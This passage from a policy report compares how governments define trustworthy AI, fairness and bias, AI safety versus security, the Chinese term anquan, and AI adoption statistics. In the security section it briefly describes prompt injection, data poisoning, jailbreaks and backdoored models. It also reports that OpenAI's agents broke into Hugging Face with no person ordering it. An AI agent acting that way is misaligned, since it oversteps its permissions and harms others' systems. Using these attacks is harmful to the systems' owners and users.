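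Stix regards the EU's "trustworthy AI" as the one term of this kind that a government body had defined through clear, verifiable requirements. Other governments then adopted the term without the definition. The G20 left it undefined, as did President Trump when he put it in the title of a December 2020 executive order. Even the EU, in a joint statement with the United States, referred to the OECD's principles instead of its own guidelines. No law controls who may call a product trustworthy, so a company can use the word as advertising.

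Stix also counts the OECD among those who diluted the EU's idea, but the dates don't quite fit. An OECD committee approved its draft in March 2019, a few weeks before the EU's experts published their final guidelines. The committee could have borrowed from the EU's first draft, public since December 2018, but it could not have diluted the final version.

Stix also objects to the word "trustworthy". People trust one another when they cannot check each other's intentions. Airline passengers don't need to trust an aircraft in this way, because they can rely on the engineers who tested it and the regulator who approved it. Calling software trustworthy may therefore encourage people to ask for less evidence than they should.

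"Rights-respecting" is the least fashionable of the four adjectives, but often the most useful to someone with a grievance. A claimant who loses a benefit because of a biased system cannot enforce the OECD's principles, but may be able to bring a discrimination claim or complain to the data-protection regulator. The EU later wrote fundamental rights into its AI Act, which is binding. Rights still leave gaps because they protect only the interests that some law already recognises.

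### Five countries and six shared words

Probasco and Curlee, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, wanted to know whether American allies mean the same thing by the same principles. They looked for countries that belonged to NATO or two smaller security groupings, invested heavily in AI, and had high-level policy documents that explained ethical terms. Nine qualified, and they chose five for geographic spread: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. They took documents from the highest authority they could find in each country, then labelled and grouped the relevant passages over several rounds of reading.

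Six principles appeared in all five countries, though their definitions varied: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States include discrimination in their definitions of fairness, but only Japan lists protected characteristics, such as age, race and religion. Canada's directive instead uses procedural fairness, an older idea from its administrative law that entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a decision without undue delay, a chance to respond, and reasons for the decision. A system that took two years to decide every claim could therefore meet Australia's definition of fairness but not Canada's.

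"Safety" is not among the six because only the United States and Australia treat it as a separate principle. The American documents connect it with security flaws and malicious use, while the Australian documents connect it with reliability, meaning that a system does what its makers intended. If an American official asks an Australian supplier whether a chatbot is safe, the official may be asking about hacking while the supplier answers about error rates.

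Probasco and Curlee do not think these differences amount to serious disagreement. They worry about companies having to satisfy detailed rules that each country has built on its own definition. They acknowledge that their comparison is uneven. The British material is detailed guidance on data-protection law, while the Japanese documents are voluntary principles for companies. A subject may appear in the British guidance but not in the Japanese principles only because the guidance is longer.

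Definitions can also differ within one government. The US standards agency, NIST, includes "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But according to a CSET research summary, the Energy and Defense departments have their own ethics frameworks that do not align well.

Both American documents in the comparison date from 2020, during Trump's first term. They treat discrimination as part of unfairness, and Trump's December 2020 order uses the phrase "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties" five times. In his second term, Trump used "bias" to mean something else.

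### Two meanings of bias

Regulators mostly use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of groups, but they still have to choose how to measure it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said a tool that American courts used to help with bail and sentencing was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly rated them as high risk more often. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Probasco and Curlee use the case to show that people can agree on the statistics and still disagree about what is fair.

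Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. The tool flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 400 reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 160 reoffend. A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the tool is fair in Northpointe's sense. But among people who would not have reoffended, it wrongly flags 20% of the first group (100 of 500) and only 5% of the second (40 of 800), which is the kind of disparity ProPublica complained about. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise all the relevant figures, so somebody has to decide which kind of error matters most.

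Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", addresses ideological slant in the text and images produced by large language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that make uncertainty clear, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main offending ideology. A vendor that breaks these terms, fails to fix the breach and loses the contract must pay for removing the system.

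The case for the order starts with an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, because its developers had trained it to show diverse groups of people. Officials who use AI need true answers, and a developer that quietly builds political views into a model gains influence over everyone who consults it. Even people who share that developer's politics have reason to worry, because the next developer's may be different. The government was also acting as a customer. Trump wrote that it should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but had a duty not to buy untruthful ones.

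Regulators base their case on the people a system judges, such as defendants and benefits claimants, who cannot choose a different system. A model can unfairly refuse them without expressing a political opinion, so finding the problem requires comparing results across groups rather than reading the model's text. Discrimination law in many countries already involves such comparisons, and an auditor can repeat them.

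Suppose an American agency uses a language model to flag suspicious benefit claims for a fraud check. It wrongly flags 40 of every 1,000 honest claimants who are native English speakers, and 120 of every 1,000 who learned English later. It gives short, factual reasons for each flag and never mentions politics. This system passes the test of ideological neutrality but fails the comparison between groups. If the vendor retrains the model so that it wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants in both groups, but it now adds an unrequested paragraph about systemic racism to each set of reasons, it passes the comparison between groups but fails the neutrality test.

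A vendor could satisfy both tests by closing the gap and leaving out the paragraph. The tests become hard to reconcile when the vendor closes the gap by deliberately allowing for past disadvantage, which a regulator may see as the remedy but a procurement officer as the ideology. Trump had also told agencies in April 2025 to rely much less on unequal results as evidence of discrimination. Supporters of that policy argue that groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool, which is sometimes true, as in the bail example.

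Ideological neutrality is the harder of the two to measure because many political questions have no agreed neutral answer. The order is also hard to use as a guide to neutrality because it singles out one side's ideas. Its defenders can reply that the text gives DEI as an example and would cover other dogmas too. How far it does would depend on whether officials ever applied it to bias they agreed with.

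### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many people in AI ethics think they lose out when politicians discuss human extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought that fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues the opposite, and Silva quotes him as saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

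The claim could be about public concern, government spending or research topics. The best evidence is on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

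Reading the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first study, these readers also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating. Every group in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

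One contrary result came from the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and the larger third study found no such drop. The third study had no British participants, so it does not rule out an effect in Britain, but the evidence for one is weak.

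These experiments are good evidence against the simple view that public fear of one risk drives out fear of another. However, they measured only the effect of reading five headlines once, while critics are complaining about years of coverage.

They also cannot settle the argument about budgets. A participant could give every risk a high score, but a minister who assigns ten more people to biological weapons has ten fewer for hiring discrimination, unless the finance ministry pays for extra staff. Ministers and their advisers make these decisions without polling the public on each one, and an adviser may hear about extinction every week. To test the claim, someone would have to compare spending and staff numbers over several years and estimate what governments would have done otherwise. Even apparent examples are ambiguous. When Britain chose in 2025 to leave bias out of its testing institute's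 work, it was also turning towards security and crime.

Silva's study used a language model to help classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, but they fell from nine-tenths of the two fields' combined output to slightly less than half. If safety research took something from ethics, it was probably growth that ethics might otherwise have had, which can't be measured by counting published papers.

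Nearly three-quarters of the new safety papers dealt with interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which are not obviously about extinction either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deception, biological risk, controlling hostile models or testing for dangerous abilities. It would be strange to call a paper on the internal workings of a language model doomsday talk, although alignment researchers might say that interpretability ultimately helps to prevent extinction.

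Silva's main objection is about whose harm counts as a safety problem. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this result is partly due to the study's definitions, under which most research on social bias counted as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a matter of safety, a finding that does not depend on those definitions. The others include papers showing that filters against toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Such filters are a safety measure, so their failures could easily count as safety failures.

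### How far apart the researchers are

Complaints in both directions account for some of the distance between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller discuss both the charge of distraction and engineers' complaint that ethics research is hard to apply. A developer told that a system should be just or inclusive may have no idea what to change in the code.

AI ethics and AI safety papers rarely argue with each other, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's literature map. A language model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 discussed both sets of concerns without much connection between them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. About 1.5% of ethics papers made such an attack, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Public quarrels between the fields are therefore a poor guide to the literature, where 75% of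 ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

The percentages for the small categories are less certain than they appear. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement is weaker evidence that the model classifies accurately.

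Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics. It also found that 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the "safety" and "ethics" labels had been assigned at random.

They also report that the connection between the two fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so most of the concentration is a feature of academic networks in general, in which a few people have a very large number of co-authors.

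In their data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude measure, because someone can mention fairness without doing any research on it. Even so, the overlap suggests that the two groups have some awareness of each other's problems.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many problems shared by AI safety and AI ethics, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two fields overlap most directly on how to teach a model human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are and who was left out. About a quarter of the papers that tried to connect the fields worked on such training methods, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with making models robust against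 attack, the part of safety research closest to security.

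## AI security: protecting AI, protecting people from its misuse, and protecting the state

Computer-security specialists mostly use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from people who want to steal them, tamper with them or knock them offline. According to Axios, experts agree on this meaning even though they disagree about AI safety. Governments also use the term for stopping people from using AI for weapons, cyber-attacks or crime, for defending networks with AI, and for staying ahead of rival states.

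| Meaning | Bodies that typically use it | Typical threat | Typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting AI systems | Cyber agencies and standards bodies | A thief copies a model, or an attacker corrupts its training data | Access controls, encryption, checks on data |
| Preventing misuse | Testing institutes, police and interior ministries | A criminal gets a model to write malicious software | Tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards that make the model refuse |
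| Defending networks with AI | Cyber-defence teams in government and business | Intruders whom human analysts would notice too late | Software that spots attacks and starts the response |
| National advantage | Defence, intelligence and export-control agencies | A rival state develops better AI first | Export controls, investment at home |

In December 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity that covers protecting AI, protecting the state and part of protecting people from AI misuse. In it, NIST tells organisations to secure their AI systems, use AI to defend themselves, and prepare for attackers who use AI. A month later, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) was much narrower. CAISI, part of NIST, asked how to make AI agents secure, and asked people not to comment on the misuse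 of agents for cyber-attacks.

The fourth meaning is most common among people who work on foreign policy. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), for example, describes China's advanced AI as a risk to American national security. A rival's model can be a security problem in this sense even if it is well protected and nobody misuses it.

These aims can conflict. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody needs to steal it, and people who defend small networks get a useful tool. But criminals can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and engineers in a rival state can study it. Officials who disagree about whether open models are good for security may both be right, because they mean different things by "security".

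### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually aim to protect three properties, known as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when users need it. For GOV.UK Chat, confidentiality would apply to users' stored questions, integrity to the official guidance behind the answers, and availability to whether a claimant can get an answer at all. The cyber-attack that took DWP's benefits services offline was at least an attack on availability.

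AI gives attackers new ways to compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes attacks on confidentiality that reconstruct a model's training data from its answers, or determine whether a particular record was in the data. If a hospital trained a model on patient records, the second kind of attack could reveal that someone had been a patient. An attacker can damage integrity by "poisoning" the training data with false examples, or by prompt injection, which often means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them. Attacks on availability, such as flooding a self-driving car's communications with network traffic, are more familiar.

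*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) adds accountability to the triad. People increasingly give AI agents their own passwords and permissions, and someone must be able to trace how the agents use them. Cisco sells security products and so benefits from a broad definition, but the addition makes sense. Without it, if an agent deletes a file from its owner's account, the records might show only that the owner deleted it.

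### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain why this matters with an example. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a number she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. In a very simple version, the checksum is the sum of the digits, so the checksum for "pay 100" is 1. If noise turns the message into "pay 700", Bob gets 7 and knows that something is wrong. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can change the checksum to 7 as well. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob have.

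A checksum can catch random errors, but an attacker can look for a way around it. This is a good reason to keep evidence about safety separate from evidence about security. A safety tester can estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong answers by asking it a representative sample of questions. That average is of little use to a security tester, because an attacker will look for the one question that works and keep asking it.

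Lin and colleagues hope that clearly distinguishing AI safety from AI security will help governments write better rules. Safety rules would cover testing before release, and security rules would cover cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. Lin and colleagues compare an AI system to a building, which needs both sound foundations and good locks. A medical system might keep patients' records secret and still give some groups of patients worse diagnoses.

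Their two definitions do not cover some deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open model that has no safeguards and uses it to write convincing emails to pensioners. The fraud falls outside the definition of safety because the harm is intentional, and outside the definition of security because nobody has attacked the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security matter, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* counts it as a safety matter. Misuse is also a large part of what British ministers meant by "security" when they renamed their testing institute.

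Another approach is to distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows this test from two engineers, Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety is about the system harming its environment, and security is about the environment harming the system. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a European company, draws a similar line between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from malicious people. By this test the fraud would be a safety problem, because the pensioners are outside the system. But the lawyer also lists "misuse or weaponization" as a consequence of poor security, so the distinction isn't easy to apply consistently.

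### Three hard cases

Suppose a student persuades a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, just to see whether the trick works. The student deliberately broke a safeguard but meant no harm. Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a security problem because attackers use them, while Axios reported that some people with a broad view of safety count them as a safety problem. The distinction matters little to the developer, since a burglar could type the same words and the same fix would stop both users.

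Intent matters more when someone has to decide what happens to the user, but a provider usually sees only what the user typed. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, avoids this problem by basing the decision on the user's conduct, regardless of their reasons. Providers have to set and announce limits on how often a user may enter prohibited material, and take measures such as suspending the service for users who exceed them.

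An attacker could poison the data that a hospital uses to train a scan-reading model by adding false examples, causing the model to miss a tumour. The doctor and the patient would experience this as an accident, just as they would if tired staff had mislabelled the same scans. Lin and colleagues would reasonably call it a security breach that led to a safety failure, but intent then helps to classify only the cause, not the harm. Governments have to deal with both the cause and the harm. A cyber agency might look for the attacker while a health regulator finds the affected patients and decides whether to withdraw the model.

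Zhao describes what can happen when reviewers think about only one of these. A manufacturer argues that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes a setting in the car's perception system. Reviewers who treat this only as a safety problem may ask whether the list of hazards is long enough without ever asking for evidence about the update system.

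Sources differ on whether a model that acts against its operator is a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues put a model with misaligned objectives under safety, and the possible adversaries they name are all human (hackers, criminals, foreign states and malicious insiders). CAISI put such a model under security. In its request for information, it listed three kinds of risk to AI agents: attacks through data, hidden "backdoors" that somebody has placed in a model, and "uncompromised models" that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. In announcing the request, NIST also warned that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

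CAISI was in effect classifying problems by what they damage. If an agent copies private files to a public website, it has broken confidentiality whether a hacker told it to or it was pursuing a badly specified goal. Some defences also work in both cases. Under the principle of "least privilege", each part of a system gets only the access it needs, which limits the damage a hijacked or misaligned agent can do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had a security breach, although no person had ordered the attack. For OpenAI it was also a safety failure, at least if safety means keeping AI under control.

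It is hard to say where this approach should stop. Researchers at Princeton University told CAISI that an agent can threaten security without being misaligned, because agents often produce different results when given the same task under identical conditions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, pointed out that several agents can cause harm together even if each one follows the rules, and warned that many agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at once. These risks seem real. But if any unreliable behaviour that damages data is a security problem, so are many ordinary software bugs, and there is little difference between safety and security.

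### One Chinese word for both

Chinese speakers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, as some other analysts do. Sheehan thinks that Communist Party leaders who called for AI to be *anquan* used to mean mostly national security and sovereign control over the technology. China's first AI regulations required companies to evaluate the *anquan* of their algorithms, mainly to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. Policy advisers also like to repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is "the greatest threat to security". Falling behind in AI is therefore an *anquan* problem too, which is close to the fourth meaning in English.

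Context sometimes clarifies what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English translation rendered as "safety". Sheehan concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, because the sentence followed food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public emergencies, while AI-generated content came up in another section. But an official explainer then mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, so the scope remained uncertain.

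Translators of Chinese AI policy documents can disagree about whether to use "safety" or "security". The official English title of China's 2025 standard for generative AI services uses "basic security requirements", but translators at CSET chose "safety" because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance from bodies under China's internet regulator, has "safety" in its official English title, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both words in translating a report from a Chinese government-linked research academy that covers jailbreaks, failures of value alignment and the flood of low-quality AI content.

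Neither English word fits everything in the generative AI standard. It lists 31 risks:

- eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, but also the promotion of violence and false information
- nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health
- five concern commercial violations, such as infringing copyright
- seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
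- two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine

Providers test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering all of these, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system and history, which makes it harder to pass by refusing anything political. Providers must also check their models for backdoors. Officials in London or Washington would probably divide this work among people responsible for ethics, safety and security, and would leave out much of the political part.

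Alex Colville argues in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that China's view of AI safety puts the political part first. Colville cites sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, that treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two only praised the government's work, and the third recommended some programmes and praised official ones. Colville thinks a shared vocabulary has misled Western researchers who say that China shares their safety concerns.

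A few questions to chatbots prove little, but the text of the standard supports much of Colville's argument. However, the standard covers training data and generated content in services for the public, so one would not expect it to include rules about runaway agents. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out two months after Colville's article, covers a wider range of problems. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its warnings about falling demand for labour, criminals who retrain open models, terrorists who use AI to learn about weapons, and loss of human control. The framework's remedies include a "circuit breaker" for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, though, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has been the main motive for the binding rules. Colville therefore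 seems right about what Chinese regulators enforce, but Chinese experts use *anquan* for many of the dangers that worry their Western counterparts.

Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposed in May 2026 that engineers and academics keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anquan* currently covers both, which makes some research topics hard to name. "Security-informed safety", the study of how attacks can undermine a safety case, translates as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Diplomats already use *anbao* for arrangements to protect people and property, such as a scheme between China and Peru for Chinese companies in Peru. Zhao prefers it to *anfang*, which makes people think of burglar alarms and security cameras.

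The most serious objection, in Zhao's view, is that *anquan* is already in the names of laws, standards and university subjects. The proposal would not change those names. Authors would still quote the official title of the Cybersecurity Law, for instance, but use *anbao* in their own analysis. Zhao answers the complaint that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by pointing out that "firewall" was once a building term. Zhao expects people to stop using the new word if it doesn't help.

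The new word could well help engineers who have to state exactly what a piece of evidence supports, but it would help policymakers less. English has separate words for "safety" and "security", and its speakers still disagree about which one covers jailbreaks. It is also unclear which Chinese word would cover incitement to subvert state power, since a chatbot that produces it may be neither faulty nor under attack.

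### What governments gain and lose by calling it security

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains why the word "security" appeals to American politicians. They increasingly see technology as a form of national power, and some associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject. Cyber and defence agencies also already have staff, budgets and legal powers, so a minister who calls a problem "security" does not have to build a new organisation.

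The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues for security work on economic grounds. It says companies and government agencies delay or abandon plans to use AI agents because they lack reliable security standards, so better standards would speed up adoption. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that respondents to CAISI widely agreed that security worries were holding back adoption. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who answer a government request about security probably already think it important. The agreement between the America First Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute is more telling, because both want better security for agents despite having very different worries about AI.

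The Center for AI Policy understands the appeal of Britain's new focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and biological weapons, but argues against it. It compares this focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. AI that malfunctions in a power grid or a water system could do enormous damage without anyone misusing it. This is a strong objection to an agency that works only on misuse. It is a weaker objection to one that defines security as CAISI did, because that definition includes "uncompromised models", which can malfunction too.

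Unfairness is harder to treat as a security problem. A biased benefits system can turn down the wrong people even if its data stays confidential, its code is unaltered and it never goes offline. Axios raised the concern that a narrow security approach could leave out bias. But a government can define security to cover unfairness, as China did when it listed nine kinds of discrimination in its "security requirements".

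Security work can also reduce transparency about AI systems. Lin and colleagues note that the explanations engineers use to find faults in a model can also show attackers where it is weak. A claimant who asks why a system flagged their application might be told that an answer would help fraudsters, and that may be true. CAISI asked which kinds of disclosure could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how companies could share such information securely. It promised to publish all relevant replies unredacted but told respondents to leave out confidential business information, which probably includes many of the useful details about weaknesses.

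## AI innovation and AI adoption: building new systems and putting them to use

Governments have an agreed definition of innovation, but it is meant for statisticians and ministers rarely use it. It comes from the *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a guide to business surveys that the OECD publishes with Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The manual defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or business process that differs significantly from the firm's earlier ones and has been put on the market or "brought into use" by the firm. Because the comparison is only with the firm's own past, a hotel that starts answering guests' emails with another company's chatbot has innovated, as long as the change is significant for that hotel.

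Much of AI adoption therefore counts as innovation, and the OECD says its definition "also includes diffusion". A laboratory that trains a model but neither releases nor uses it has carried out "innovation activities" but has not yet produced an innovation. A product that nobody buys still counts if customers could have bought it. An innovation doesn't have to benefit society, and the OECD notes that one can cause safety, health or environmental problems.

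In policy, "innovation" is nearly always a compliment. It usually means building AI, while "adoption" means using it.

### Three meanings of innovation in policy

In its most familiar sense, AI innovation means new products and research. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used the term this way in a February 2025 written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan aimed for "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world". A cluster is a group of companies, researchers and investors who work near one another.

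President Trump had used two other meanings a month earlier, in the order he issued after repealing Biden's. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dominance is relative, so American companies could release better products every year and still fail to achieve it if Chinese companies improved faster.

Trump also wrote that earlier policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". In this third meaning, innovation is what companies do once the government stops obstructing them. People who use the word this way have a serious argument. A reporting duty costs money, which burdens a company with ten engineers more than it burdens Google. Officials may also be too cautious, because they see the harm a bad product causes but not the good an abandoned one would have done.

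The three aims often need different policies. A government that pays for university researchers' computing time supports new research without repealing any rules. If the researchers publish their methods, foreign rivals can use them, which helps the field but may shrink a national lead. Limits on chip exports may protect that lead, but they are regulations, and they stop American chipmakers from selling to some customers. A minister who promises a "pro-innovation" policy could mean any of these.

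CAISI, the American testing body, has had "innovation" in its name since June 2025. Carvao (2025) interpreted the name change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

### How many firms use AI

The usual measure of adoption is the share of firms that use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% had used AI, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, compared with about 12% in September 2023.

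Most American firms are tiny and the British headline figure leaves out the smallest firms, so it is fairer to compare firms of similar size. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results of six successive Census surveys for each size of American firm. The ONS publishes British figures by size, and also cites two research projects that surveyed workers or executives in both countries.

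| Who uses AI | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms with 250 or more employees (official surveys) | 40.7%, average to October 2026 | 49%, June 2026 |
| The smallest firms (official surveys) | 23.3%, with 1–4 employees | 28%, with 0–9 employees |
| Workers, for their job | 43%, early 2026 | 36%, early 2026 |
| Firms, according to senior executives | 78% | 71% |

Official surveys show more AI use in Britain than in the United States, but international surveys show the opposite. The wording of the official surveys probably explains the difference. The ONS shows businesses a list of technologies and counts any firm that uses at least one. The Census Bureau asks a single question about AI use in the past two weeks and gives some examples. A list may remind people of tools they don't think of as AI. The international surveys are a better guide to which country uses AI more,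 because they are designed to compare countries.

Estimates for one country can differ even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. The figures differ partly because the first counts firms and the others count workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If all of those firms and no others used AI, fewer than 1% of firms would use it, but more than half of workers would have an employer that did.

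Differences of this kind probably explain less of the gap between the two business surveys than the considerable share Allen attributes to them. In a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting by employment raises the share of firms using AI from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter a good deal. Executives may know more about what their firms do, or feel pressure to say they use AI. Census respondents may think the survey covers only serious use.

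Changes in survey wording also make it hard to track adoption over time. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about use in any business function. In manufacturing, the reported rate more than doubled when the wording changed, according to Allen. Willison's figures show a rise from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026 among firms with at least 250 employees. It is unclear how much of that rise was real growth.

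On 19 October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, because Trump had renamed AI. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. At the end of 2025, 10–11% of firms answered that they did not know. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the figure at 13.9% and notes that no one has established a link with the new name. The bureau replaced its examples at the same time, so even a sudden jump would be hard to attribute to the name alone.

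### How much they use it

A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot to tidy letters or the whole company depends on AI. For this reason, the ONS added questions in June 2026 about how extensively firms use AI. Among firms with ten or more employees that used AI, only 10% reported using it extensively. The average adopter used 1.6 of the listed technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023. Large firms are more likely to use AI, but among firms that use it, very small ones are more likely to use it extensively (17%, compared with 9% of the largest).

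Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found similarly shallow use in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives reported that 69% of their firms used AI, but their own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These results are already becoming outdated, because AI agents have improved a great deal since the paper first appeared in February 2026.

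Another way to measure adoption is to count the businesses that pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product. This figure doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey question, but it misses free tools and includes subscriptions that staff rarely use. Ramp's customers may also be unusually keen on new software.

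Governments can count their own uses of AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* explains that American federal agencies have to update an inventory of theirs at least once a year. The inventory shows how many projects an agency has, but not how many people use each one. One entry might be a tool for five analysts and the next a chatbot for a million claimants.

### Leading in one and lagging in the other

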